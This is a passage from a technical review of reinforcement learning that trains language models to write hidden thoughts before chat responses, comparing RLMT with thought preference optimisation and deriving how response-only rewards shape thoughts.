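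Training on a mix of tasks may also change how a model plans. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) includes two sample thoughts from a model trained on math, chat and instruction following together. Neither has the clear step-by-step plan seen in models trained only on chat.

### Prompts, teachers and reward models

The choice of prompts made a large difference. Starting from the warm-started Llama base model, the thinking policy reached a chat average of 35.4 with WildChat prompts, 32.2 with UltraFeedback, which Wu and colleagues had used for their best results, and 25.5 with a random sample from a broader training collection. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback's prompts are too simple and that the broader collection has too much math and too many attempts to break safety rules. They ran this test only on thinking models, so it's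 unclear whether harder prompts help thinking models in particular or training in general.

More prompts helped too. The average rose from 32.1 with 2,000 prompts to 33.8 with 4,000 and 35.4 with the full set.

The advantage of thinking does not appear to depend on Gemini, which is itself a thinking model. When the team repeated the warm start with text from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, thinking still gave the higher score after GRPO, 36.7 to 33.2. The lead had again been larger before reinforcement learning, at 5.4 points.

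Changing the reward model moved the scores far more than adding thoughts did:

| Reward model | Direct, chat average | Thinking, chat average | Direct, MMLU-Redux | Thinking, MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (main runs) | 32.1 | 35.4 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-Reward V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 58.9 | 54.6 |

Thoughts improved chat performance with all three reward models. ArmoRM, the judge used for the best results of thought preference optimisation, barely improved the direct model, which started at 7.1. The team also concludes that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat. This seems inconsistent with the second row, where the thinking model's MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 to 47.7 after reinforcement learning, although its scores on the other three benchmarks outside chat rose.

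### People as judges

Language models assigned all the chat scores. To check them, the team ranked three responses to each of 50 random WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The thinking version of the warm-started Llama base model beat its direct baseline 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60%.

This agrees with the automated judges, but it is weak evidence because, with only 50 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 62 to 38 about 12% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model lost partly because it wrote very short responses, such as a bare list of places to visit. The human judges preferred short responses for some math questions but disliked them elsewhere.

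### Do the responses depend on the thoughts?

The warm-started Llama policy wrote about 260 tokens of thought per prompt by default. Bhaskar and colleagues varied this length after training. In one condition, they closed the thought before it reached 128 tokens. In another, whenever the model stopped before 513 tokens, they appended "Wait, let's re-analyze the plan to make a better response" and let it continue.

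| Length of thought | Chat average | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 128 tokens | 27.2 | 73.3 | 56.3 |
| About 260 tokens (unconstrained) | 35.4 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Over 512 tokens | 37.5 | 82.7 | 60.5 |

The responses clearly depend on the thoughts that precede them. When its thought was cut short, the policy did worse on chat than the baseline that never thinks, which scored 32.1. Some of that loss may come from the interruption itself, since the policy had always finished its plan before and had no practice writing from an unfinished one.

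Going from 260 tokens to more than 512 gained only about two points, and about three quarters of that came from WildBench. Math models often use thousands of tokens, perhaps because they use them differently. According to *R2-Write* (2026), reasoning models mostly plan in open-ended writing and seldom verify or backtrack, which they do in math.

Prompting a model to think before it responds, without training it to do so, can lower its scores. When the team instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8% and its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their eight-billion-parameter model before training it.

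The team also tried giving the reward model the thought along with the response. The average over the seven main benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, with especially large losses on chat. They infer that the reward model is poorly calibrated for scoring thoughts, which is plausible for a model trained on comparisons of finished responses.

This supports hiding thoughts from that sort of judge, but not from every judge. Liu and colleagues improved results with a checklist judge built to read thoughts, and they rewarded only the part of its score that the response's score didn't predict. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.5 in their data, so the checklist measured something that the response score didn't.

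### Comparison with thought preference optimisation

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared RLMT with thought preference optimisation on the Llama base model. With a warm start, RLMT averaged 35.4 on chat and thought preference optimisation averaged 27.0. Without a warm start, they scored 15.6 and −4.6, respectively.

The choice of algorithm looks more important here than thinking, which can't explain these gaps because both methods train it. The warm-started direct baseline, trained with GRPO and without thoughts, scored 32.1, which also beat thought preference optimisation by five points. Within RLMT, the warm-started thinking Llama scored 35.4 with GRPO, 25.2 with PPO and 21.7 with DPO.

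The zero comparison is also a hard test for Wu and colleagues' method, which they designed for a model that could already answer well. An untrained base model writes few good responses, so the best of eight may still be poor. RLMT's own DPO version did badly from the same starting point, at −21.1.

### What the pairing leaves uncontrolled

A thinking model writes more tokens per request than the direct baseline. A stricter baseline would use the same number of tokens, for example by writing two responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores higher. That comparison would be more useful to a developer deciding whether thoughts are worth the extra tokens.

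Response length is less of a concern because it grew by similar amounts with and without thinking. During reinforcement learning, the warm-started Llama base model's responses grew by an average of 166 words in the direct version and 170 in the thinking version. These word counts cover only one pair, but AlpacaEval scores are also corrected for length, and thinking scored 3 to 13 points higher in all six GRPO pairs. In the zero run with Llama, both the thoughts and the responses grew longer during training.

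The warm start is a more serious problem. The thinking model and its baseline were trained on the same Gemini responses, but the thinking model was also trained on a plan for each one. This gave it more text from a stronger model, including an explanation of how each response came about. The early leads in the first table are consistent with this advantage. A baseline trained on an equal amount of additional Gemini text would show how much the plans helped because they were plans, rather than simply more text. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement amplifies traits the model already had and how much is new learning from the warm start or the reinforcement learning.

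The direct baseline may also start to reason during training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking. After a single GRPO update on its responses, its internal activations moved towards those of its thinking mode, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Rewarding correct responses and penalising wrong ones both had this effect. If preference rewards do the same, some direct baselines have learned to reason inside the visible response, and the comparison understates what reasoning contributes. Nobody has shown this for the Llama and Qwen2.5 baselines in the RLMT experiments.

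### Later comparisons

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports an independent experiment that resembles the zero runs. It used reinforcement learning to train two policies on very long pieces of writing, one that thinks first and one that answers directly. The thinking policy's writing scores started near zero, because it first had to learn the format, but later overtook the direct policy's. Its thoughts grew steadily longer during training. The scores come from the reward model used in training, so they show that thinking helped the policy score higher on that reward model, but not necessarily that it wrote better.

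The closest thing to a replication is *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), which was mainly about better ways to turn a judge's comparisons into rewards but ran every method with and without thoughts. It reused the warm-start data and prompts from RLMT, trained new reward models on a different set of preferences, and showed those models only the responses.

The conventional reward model gives each response a numerical score. The paper's own ranking method has a language model compare each response with a few fixed reference responses, and the reward is proportional to how many it beats. The table shows results with three-billion-parameter reward models. The ranking method used eight reference responses and eight votes per comparison. WildBench scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

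| Policy and training | AlpacaEval, direct | AlpacaEval, thinking | WildBench, direct | WildBench, thinking | MMLU-Redux, direct | MMLU-Redux, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, warm start only | 23.7 | 27.4 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama, conventional reward | 27.6 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama, ranking reward | 34.9 | 37.5 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, warm start only | 25.6 | 27.1 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 62.7 | 60.3 |
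| Qwen, conventional reward | 26.8 | 27.8 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, ranking reward | 33.8 | 35.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 63.4 |

The main result holds up for Llama instruct. Wang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in 14 ways, and thinking scored higher than not thinking on both AlpacaEval and WildBench every time. The lead on AlpacaEval was 2.6 to 6.5 points, compared with 13.1 for the same starting model in the RLMT experiments.

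Much of that lead again came from the warm start, which alone put the thinking model 3.7 points ahead on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning widened that gap in only five of the 14 settings. On WildBench it did so in twelve, but never by more than two points. In RLMT, by contrast, Llama instruct gained almost all of its lead during reinforcement learning. The two projects used different reward models and benchmark judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

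The evidence for thinking is much weaker with Qwen instruct. Across seven reinforcement learning settings, the direct policy won two on AlpacaEval, one on WildBench, four on MATH-500, and all seven on MMLU-Redux, where it led by 0.9 to 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the warm-start data may be responsible, because many of its reasoning examples are part of open-ended chats rather than strict chains of steps. That could explain why the thoughts don't help with knowledge and math, but not why thinking's advantage on chat was so much smaller than the 7.4 points that Bhaskar and colleagues found for the same model with the same warm-start data.

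## How a score on the response reaches the thought

The RLMT runs without a warm start suggested that a score on the response can train the thought. This is possible because policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of everything in a scored output, including the thought, which the judge didn't read. A short derivation shows this, as well as why the signal is weak and which differences between thoughts it can't reflect.

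### Splitting the gradient

For a single prompt, the quantity that Bhaskar and colleagues maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z\sum_y \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,r(x,y)$$

Only the two probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The gradient of $J$ therefore has two parts:

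$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{thought term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{response term}}$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) gives this split for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The same steps work for any score, including one from a reward model. The judge's score multiplies both terms, including the gradient of the thought, which the judge never saw.

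The gradient of the thought's log-probability doesn't depend on which response came next. Averaging over the possible responses therefore turns the thought term into

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[V(x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big],\qquad V(x,z)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,r(x,y)$$

Here $V(x,z)$ is the value of the thought. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all thoughts always add up to one. If the baseline is the average score for the prompt, training makes thoughts with above-average values more probable and the rest less probable.

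The response term can use a more specific baseline, the value of the thought, which is the average score of the responses the policy would write after it. A response then gains probability if it scores above that average. This term improves what the policy writes after each thought, while the thought term changes how likely the policy is to produce each thought.

The training software estimates $V(x,z)$, the value of the thought, from the score of one response, or occasionally a few. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the responses that could have followed the thought equals $V(x,z)$, but any single score can be far from that average.

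This description fits REINFORCE exactly and GRPO approximately. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a policy against a critic that compared the policy's answers with an expert's and never saw the policy's thoughts. They left out the division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for length because they found that both introduced bias.

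### One number for the whole thought

The log-probability of a thought is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

The same score, minus the same baseline, multiplies every term in the sum. When the Neruda poem wins, the note about politics, the note about enigmatic elements and any filler between them each get equal credit in that update, whether or not it helped.

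Training on many outputs can partly separate helpful notes in the thought from irrelevant ones. Averaged over everything that might follow a token, the update to that token depends on the average score of outputs that begin that way. Updates to an irrelevant note therefore cancel out, while a helpful note becomes slightly more likely. PPO can improve this separation because its second network estimates a separate baseline at each token, though those estimates have their own errors.

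### Two thoughts with different values

The surplus can be small. For example, suppose the policy writes thought A or thought B with equal probability, and the judge gives a good response 1 and a bad one 0. Suppose also that responses are good with probability 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B.

The average score is 0.6, and the variance of the scores is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The two values, 0.7 and 0.5, each lie 0.1 from the average, so the choice of thought accounts for only $0.1^2=0.01$ of this variance, or about 4%. The other 0.23 comes from randomness in writing the response.

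Comparing one response from each thought is unreliable for the same reason. A wins with probability $0.7\times0.5=0.35$ and B wins with probability $0.3\times0.5=0.15$. Half of the comparisons are ties. B, the worse thought, wins 30% of the comparisons that have a winner.

Scoring several responses to the same thought and averaging them reduces the luck. With $k$ responses, the variance from luck falls from 0.23 to $0.23/k$:

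| Responses per thought | Share of variance due to the thought | Decided comparisons won by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 22% |
| 16 | 41% | 9% |

These gains require extra responses. If the baseline and the number of scored responses are fixed, generating a new thought for each response estimates the gradient at least as well as reusing thoughts. Reuse makes sense mainly when thoughts are long compared with responses, because it saves thinking tokens.

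Training depends on how the noise compares with the gradient over a whole batch. Let a single parameter $\phi$ set the probability of A to $\sigma(\phi)$, starting from $\phi=0$. The true gradient for $\phi$ is $0.25\times(0.7-0.5)=0.05$. An estimate from one output, with 0.6 as the baseline, has a standard deviation of about 0.24 and has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging eight outputs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.085, which is still larger than the gradient. Averaging 512 outputs, the number that Bhaskar and colleagues scored at each step, reduces it to about 0.011.

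Those 512 outputs answered 64 prompts, eight per prompt. All 512 help training choose between A and B only if the same choice comes up in all of them, such as whether to list the user's constraints before planning. A choice between two metaphors for one poem comes up only in the eight outputs for that prompt. Response-only scores should therefore train general habits of thought much more reliably than the details of particular thoughts.

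*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) reduces the noise by sampling several thoughts per question and using the average reward of the others as each thought's baseline. When the developer knows the one correct answer to a question, Zhou and colleagues have the policy write only the thought, then append that answer and compute the probability that the policy would have given it. They use that probability as the thought's value, which removes the noise from sampling a response. They prove that the resulting gradient estimate has no more variance than the usual one. In the example, the software could compute the 0.7 and 0.5 directly from the model if only one exact text counted as a good response. A poem has no single correct text, so the judge has to score whatever the policy writes.

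### The best policy under a penalty

The gradient shows the direction of each step. With the usual penalty on distance from the reference policy, it is also possible to work out where ideal training would end. Suppose that the penalty covers the whole output, thought and response together. For one prompt, training then looks for the distribution $q(z,y)$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

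The candidate is the same reweighting of the reference policy that DPO starts from, now applied to the thought and response as a pair:

$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

As before, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

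The first part doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $q=\pi^*$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives this optimum for outputs that contain a chain of reasoning and a solution, and Cai and colleagues prove the matching formula for the response alone. Wu and colleagues used DPO on whole samples, which targets the same joint optimum.

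The next step doesn't come from either paper, but it needs only a sum and a division. The score doesn't depend on the thought, so summing over thoughts leaves the exponential factor as it was:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the joint probability by this one cancels both the exponential and $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)$$

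Given the response, the distribution of thoughts is the same as it was before training. The same cancellation applies to any group of responses with equal scores. In the example with A and B, the policy from before training is the reference, and the formula gives these results:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Outputs with thought A | Good responses after A | Good responses after B | Thought A among good responses |
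|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 86.4% | 73.1% | 58.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58.3% |

The last column never changes. The policy writes good responses 60% of the time before training, 80% with $\beta=1$ and 99% with $\beta=0.25$, but the better thought becomes only slightly more common. Nearly all of the improvement comes from writing better responses after either thought. As the responses improve, the difference in value between A and B shrinks from 20 points to 13 and then to 1, so there is less reason to choose A.

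### Sound and unsound reasoning behind the same response

Suppose a model recommends the same treatment for a rash in many outputs. In 80% of them, the model works through the symptoms in its thought, and in the other 20% it misreads a symptom and reaches the recommendation by accident. The judge sees only the response, so it can't favor one route over the other. Ideal training can make the recommendation more or less common, but the 80/20 split among outputs that give it stays the same.

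Unsound reasoning can still become more or less common overall, because training changes the mix of responses. Thoughts with errors become rarer only to the extent that they tend to lead to lower scores, and they become more common if they tend to lead to higher ones.

It also matters whether the penalty covers the whole output or only the thought. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) considers penalizing only the thought but in practice penalizes the whole output, as is common. With a penalty only on thoughts, an ideal policy could learn to write the highest-scoring response after any thought. Every thought would then have the same value, so the policy's thoughts would follow the reference distribution exactly. This, too, is an inference from the objective rather than a published result.

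Without any penalty, every policy that writes only top-scoring responses is equally good under the objective, whatever it writes in its thoughts. The final thoughts therefore depend on the starting model and the path of training. Zhou and colleagues trained without a penalty. In *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Xu (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned math well without one, while a stronger 14-billion-parameter model benefited from one.

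### Why real training departs from the optimum

The result describes the end point of perfect optimisation. Real training, such as the 120 steps of RLMT, stops well before that point. During training, one thought can become more likely than another even when both lead to the same response.

A simplified policy might have a separate adjustable weight for each pair of thought and response. The average update to a weight is then proportional to the pair's current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average score. If 9% of outputs reach a high-scoring response through one thought and 1% reach it through another, the first pair's weight grows nine times as fast because the policy samples that pair nine times as often. Training therefore makes the more common thought more dominant, even if its reasoning is unsound.

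The formula also assumes that a policy can set the probability of every output independently, but a real network has limited capacity and uses the same parameters for thousands of prompts. A sound method that works on many prompts may be easier to learn than a separate shortcut for each, which would favour good reasoning. But some bad habits are just as reusable, such as stating every claim with confidence, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Limited capacity could therefore make the thoughts better or worse, and we can't tell which from the algebra.

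The table above also assumes that the policy can learn to respond well after thought B. This may be false for a hard sum, because a network does a fixed amount of computation per token and may need the written working to reach the answer. The better thought would then keep its advantage, and training would continue to favor it.

### How response tokens move the thoughts

The policy uses one set of weights to write both parts of its output. A change to those weights that makes a response more probable will usually change the probabilities of thoughts as well. Take one update of size $\eta$ that uses only the response term, with $b$ as the baseline:

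$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

For a small step, the resulting change in the log-probability of any other thought $z'$, on any prompt $x'$, is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The product at the end measures how much the two texts depend on the same parameters in the same way. It would be zero if separate networks wrote the thought and the response, but there is no reason to expect zero when one network writes both.

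*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) follows Ren and Sutherland (2024) in giving the general version of this formula for a single token. It uses the formula to trace how training on one prompt affects predictions on another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to responses of many tokens. The same calculus also covers hidden thoughts, though applying it to them is a further step.

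The thought term favours thoughts that lead to good responses, but through this route a thought can become more likely merely because it resembles a winning response in wording or tone. If a judge rewards enthusiastic emails, the notes before them may become enthusiastic too, even if that does nothing for the emails. Deleting the thought term from the loss would therefore not stop the thoughts from changing. A single update on Qwen3-8B's responses moved its activations towards its thinking mode, which is consistent with such an effect, though the update used rewards for correct answers rather than preferences.

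In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite deletion, removing the gradient from the tokens of the final answer and keeping it on the reasoning. They trained models on math problems without known answers, where a common method rewards the answer that most sampled outputs agree on. Under that method, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the model converged on the same final answer across entire batches of different problems. Training remained stable when they removed the gradient from the answer tokens.

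With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for training on known answers. The method also used a graded reward based on how common each answer was, so masking doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can learn from a reward on its answers when only its reasoning tokens receive the gradient.

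Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the penalty, which adds up over tokens. Changing a short final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning, so training changes the answer. This argument is weaker for chat, where the response may be as long as the thought.

When the weights are shared, masking does not force every improvement to come through better reasoning, though they also claim that it does. The mask removes the direct update to the answer, but an update to the reasoning tokens still changes the probability of each answer after a fixed chain of reasoning, by the same formula with reasoning and answer exchanged.

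### When reward alone produces thinking

In the cases so far, the policy always writes a thought, and the score only affects which one. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) asks when reward would lead a policy to think at all. It is puzzling that reward would ever do this, because a thought itself earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model.

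Hanna and Corrado start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, an agent in a state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards worth less. They add thought states and thought actions to this model. A thought action changes the agent's thought state but not the state of its environment, and it earns no reward. At each step the agent either thinks or acts.

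In their account of language models, the environment state is the prompt plus the output tokens that count towards the score. The tokens that don't count make up the thought state, and writing another one is a thought action. The thought state corresponds to the hidden thoughts in preference training.

The analysis makes three assumptions:

- A thought action always leads from the same states to the same next thought state, as it does when a model appends a token to its text.
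- Rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent could think forever to postpone a penalty.
- The agent can reach some positive reward from every state.

The second assumption may fail for a reward model, whose scores have no natural zero.

The first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. An agent that thinks for $k$ steps before acting receives $\gamma^k$ times what it would have received by taking the same action at once. A policy that already chooses the best action therefore gains nothing from the delay.

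Thinking can still pay for a policy that hasn't got there yet. Let $\pi$ be the current policy, $s$ the environment state, $\tau$ the thought state and $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ the discounted reward that the agent can expect. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, which repeatedly switches each state to the action that looks best under the current policy. The switch picks a thought action leading to $\tau'$ only if $\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')$ exceeds the value of every immediate action. Their theorem follows: if the policy was acting in this state and the update makes it think instead, then

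$$v_\pi(s,\tau')>v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

The policy must therefore already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. When an update produces several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a better state than the one before. Reward can teach an agent to use abilities it already has in some thought state, but the thought itself doesn't add new abilities. Experiments are needed to test whether trained language models show this pattern.

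The earlier numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the agent starts in a thought state from which it succeeds half the time, and can move to one from which it succeeds 70% of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, if the move takes one thinking step, the value of thinking is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, which is higher than the 0.5 from acting immediately. Thinking is still better if the move takes three steps (0.51), but not if it takes four (0.46).

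Hanna and Corrado show thinking emerge and then disappear in a corridor of ten positions with two thought states. The initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, the agent first switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal. After ten, it walks straight to the goal from any position.

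The claim that an optimal policy never thinks may not hold for language models. It relies on discounting, which the GRPO objective in the chat experiments does not use. Without a discount, thinking does not reduce the return, so an optimal policy may still think. The claim also assumes that the policy can store the best action for every state, and Hanna and Corrado themselves suggest that agents with limited capacity may have more use for thinking.

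A good starting policy is even more necessary when the agent learns from samples. Hanna and Corrado consider tasks with a goal and two thought states, where the agent reaches the goal with probability $p_0$ from the first state and $p_1$ from the second. If the initial policy switches from the first state to the second with probability $p_c$, thinking lowers a bound on the task's difficulty when $p_c\,p_1>p_0$. A thought that raises success from 10% to 50% would meet this condition if the policy writes it 30% of the time, but not if it writes it 5% of the time.

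To see whether language models meet the theorem's condition, the researchers tested eleven open models on sums of five four-digit numbers, with 1,000 prompts in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model had to complete the sum directly. In the other, the researchers added the correct partial sums to the prompt. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the added text ended with 20018 + 6850, leaving the model one addition to do.

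| Model | Without partial sums, accuracy (%) | With partial sums, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 96.1 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0 | 48.8 |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 4.9 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.5 | 85.2 |

All eleven models improved, including the five not shown here. The test shows that a thought state with a higher value exists for these sums. It doesn't show that the models would write the partial sums themselves or get them right. Hanna and Corrado did not train the models with reinforcement learning. For the sampling condition, the test gives a high $p_1$ and a low $p_0$ but doesn't estimate $p_c$.

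Everyday requests are a harder case. Wu's and Bhaskar's teams both found that asking an untrained model to think first could lower its win rate, so its typical thought had a lower value than no thought. This is consistent with the theorem, which needs only one available thought to be better than none. Both teams required their models to write a thought, so training could search for better thoughts before thinking was worthwhile on average.

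Hanna and Corrado used reinforcement learning in a small grid. They first trained an agent by imitation to head for one of two opposite corners, depending on which of two signals it had last emitted. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order, a task it had never practised. The signals had no effect on the grid, but emitting one could prompt the agent to head for the matching corner. The agent learned to signal the first corner, walk there, signal the second and walk back. Signals made up about 30% of its actions at first and about 15% by the end, roughly the two per episode that the task required.

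Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, whether or not they could emit signals. A pretrained agent that could not emit signals did learn the task, but much more slowly. It learned to trigger a skill by making a few moves in the matching direction, so its visible actions served the same purpose as the signals, much as a direct baseline can reason inside its response.

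## Preference losses that sum over possible thoughts

Thought preference optimisation applies the DPO loss to each thought and response together, although the judge compared only the responses. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this as a workaround. In their view, the statistically correct loss compares only the responses, whatever thoughts led to them.

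### Two versions of the loss

Their ideal is the standard DPO loss with the marginal probability of each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

In practice, developers use one sampled thought for each response:

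$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_c,y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_c,y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_r,y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_r,y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The marginal loss spreads credit for a winning poem across all the notes that could have led to it, whereas the single-thought loss gives all the credit to the notes that were sampled.

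The sum in the marginal loss has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible thoughts of just 100 tokens. A developer could instead sample some thoughts, compute the probability of the response after each one, and take the average. This can work for a short answer, but for a poem, a few dozen samples will usually miss the thoughts that contribute most to the sum. If the notes a model wrote before a 200-token poem make each token 10% more probable than other notes would, they make the whole poem about 190 million times more probable.

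*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) approximates the marginal probability with a weighted set of sampled reasoning paths. It uses the result to choose among a trained model's answers, not to train the model.

### Why a lower bound isn't enough

When a log-probability is too hard to compute, researchers often work with a lower bound. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

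$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is easy to estimate from a few thoughts. If the developer only wants to make a known answer more probable, raising the bound is sound, since the true value can't be lower than the bound. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* trains on such bounds. They become exact when the thoughts come from the policy's distribution over thoughts given the answer, and using several thoughts at once makes them tighter.

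DPO also has to make the rejected response less probable, and lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the policy writes thought A or thought B with equal probability, and gives the rejected response 20% of the time after either. The bound is $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. If training changes the response's probability to 50% after A and 1% after B, the bound drops to −2.65, but the response's overall probability rises to 25.5%.

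*GenPO++* (2026) describes a related failure in reinforcement learning methods that replace exact likelihoods with lower bounds. An update meant to make an action less likely can lower the bound without changing the action's true likelihood.

A safe version of the marginal loss therefore needs a lower bound for the chosen response and an upper bound for the rejected one. The reference policy's terms have the opposite signs, so they need the opposite bounds. Because these terms stay fixed during training, errors in them only change each pair's weight.

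Diffusion language models have the same problem. They start from masked text and fill in the words over many steps, and nobody can compute the exact probability of the finished text. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) raises a lower bound on this probability for samples that score above average and reduces an upper bound for the rest. It improved accuracy over earlier reinforcement learning methods for these models by 3.6% on GSM8K and 27.0% on Sudoku. It also changed the masking used in training, so the upper bound doesn't account for the whole gain.

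A similar upper bound exists for thoughts. For any $k\ge1$,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x,z)^k\big]$$

The upper bound is hard to estimate. In the example, the true value after training is $\log 0.255$, or −1.37. A developer who samples one thought and happens to get B would estimate the upper bound as $\log 0.01$, or −4.61, which is below the true value. Wang and colleagues also encountered this bias, and in practice blended their upper bound with the lower one, which is easier to estimate.

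*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) takes a simpler approach to diffusion models. It uses lower-bound estimates throughout the DPO loss and reduces their variance, for example by drawing more samples and coordinating those for the policy and the reference. This doesn't provide the missing guarantee.

### The same best distribution over responses

Zhu and colleagues call the marginal loss statistically optimal because it directly models preferences over final answers. Under ideal conditions and with unlimited data, though, the single-thought loss leads to the same responses. The derivation below only applies DPO's reasoning to the thought and response as a pair, but it does not come from a published source.

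It needs three assumptions:

- The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores $r(x,y)$ that depend only on the prompt and response.
- The training pairs cover every combination of thought and response.
- The policy can represent any probability distribution.

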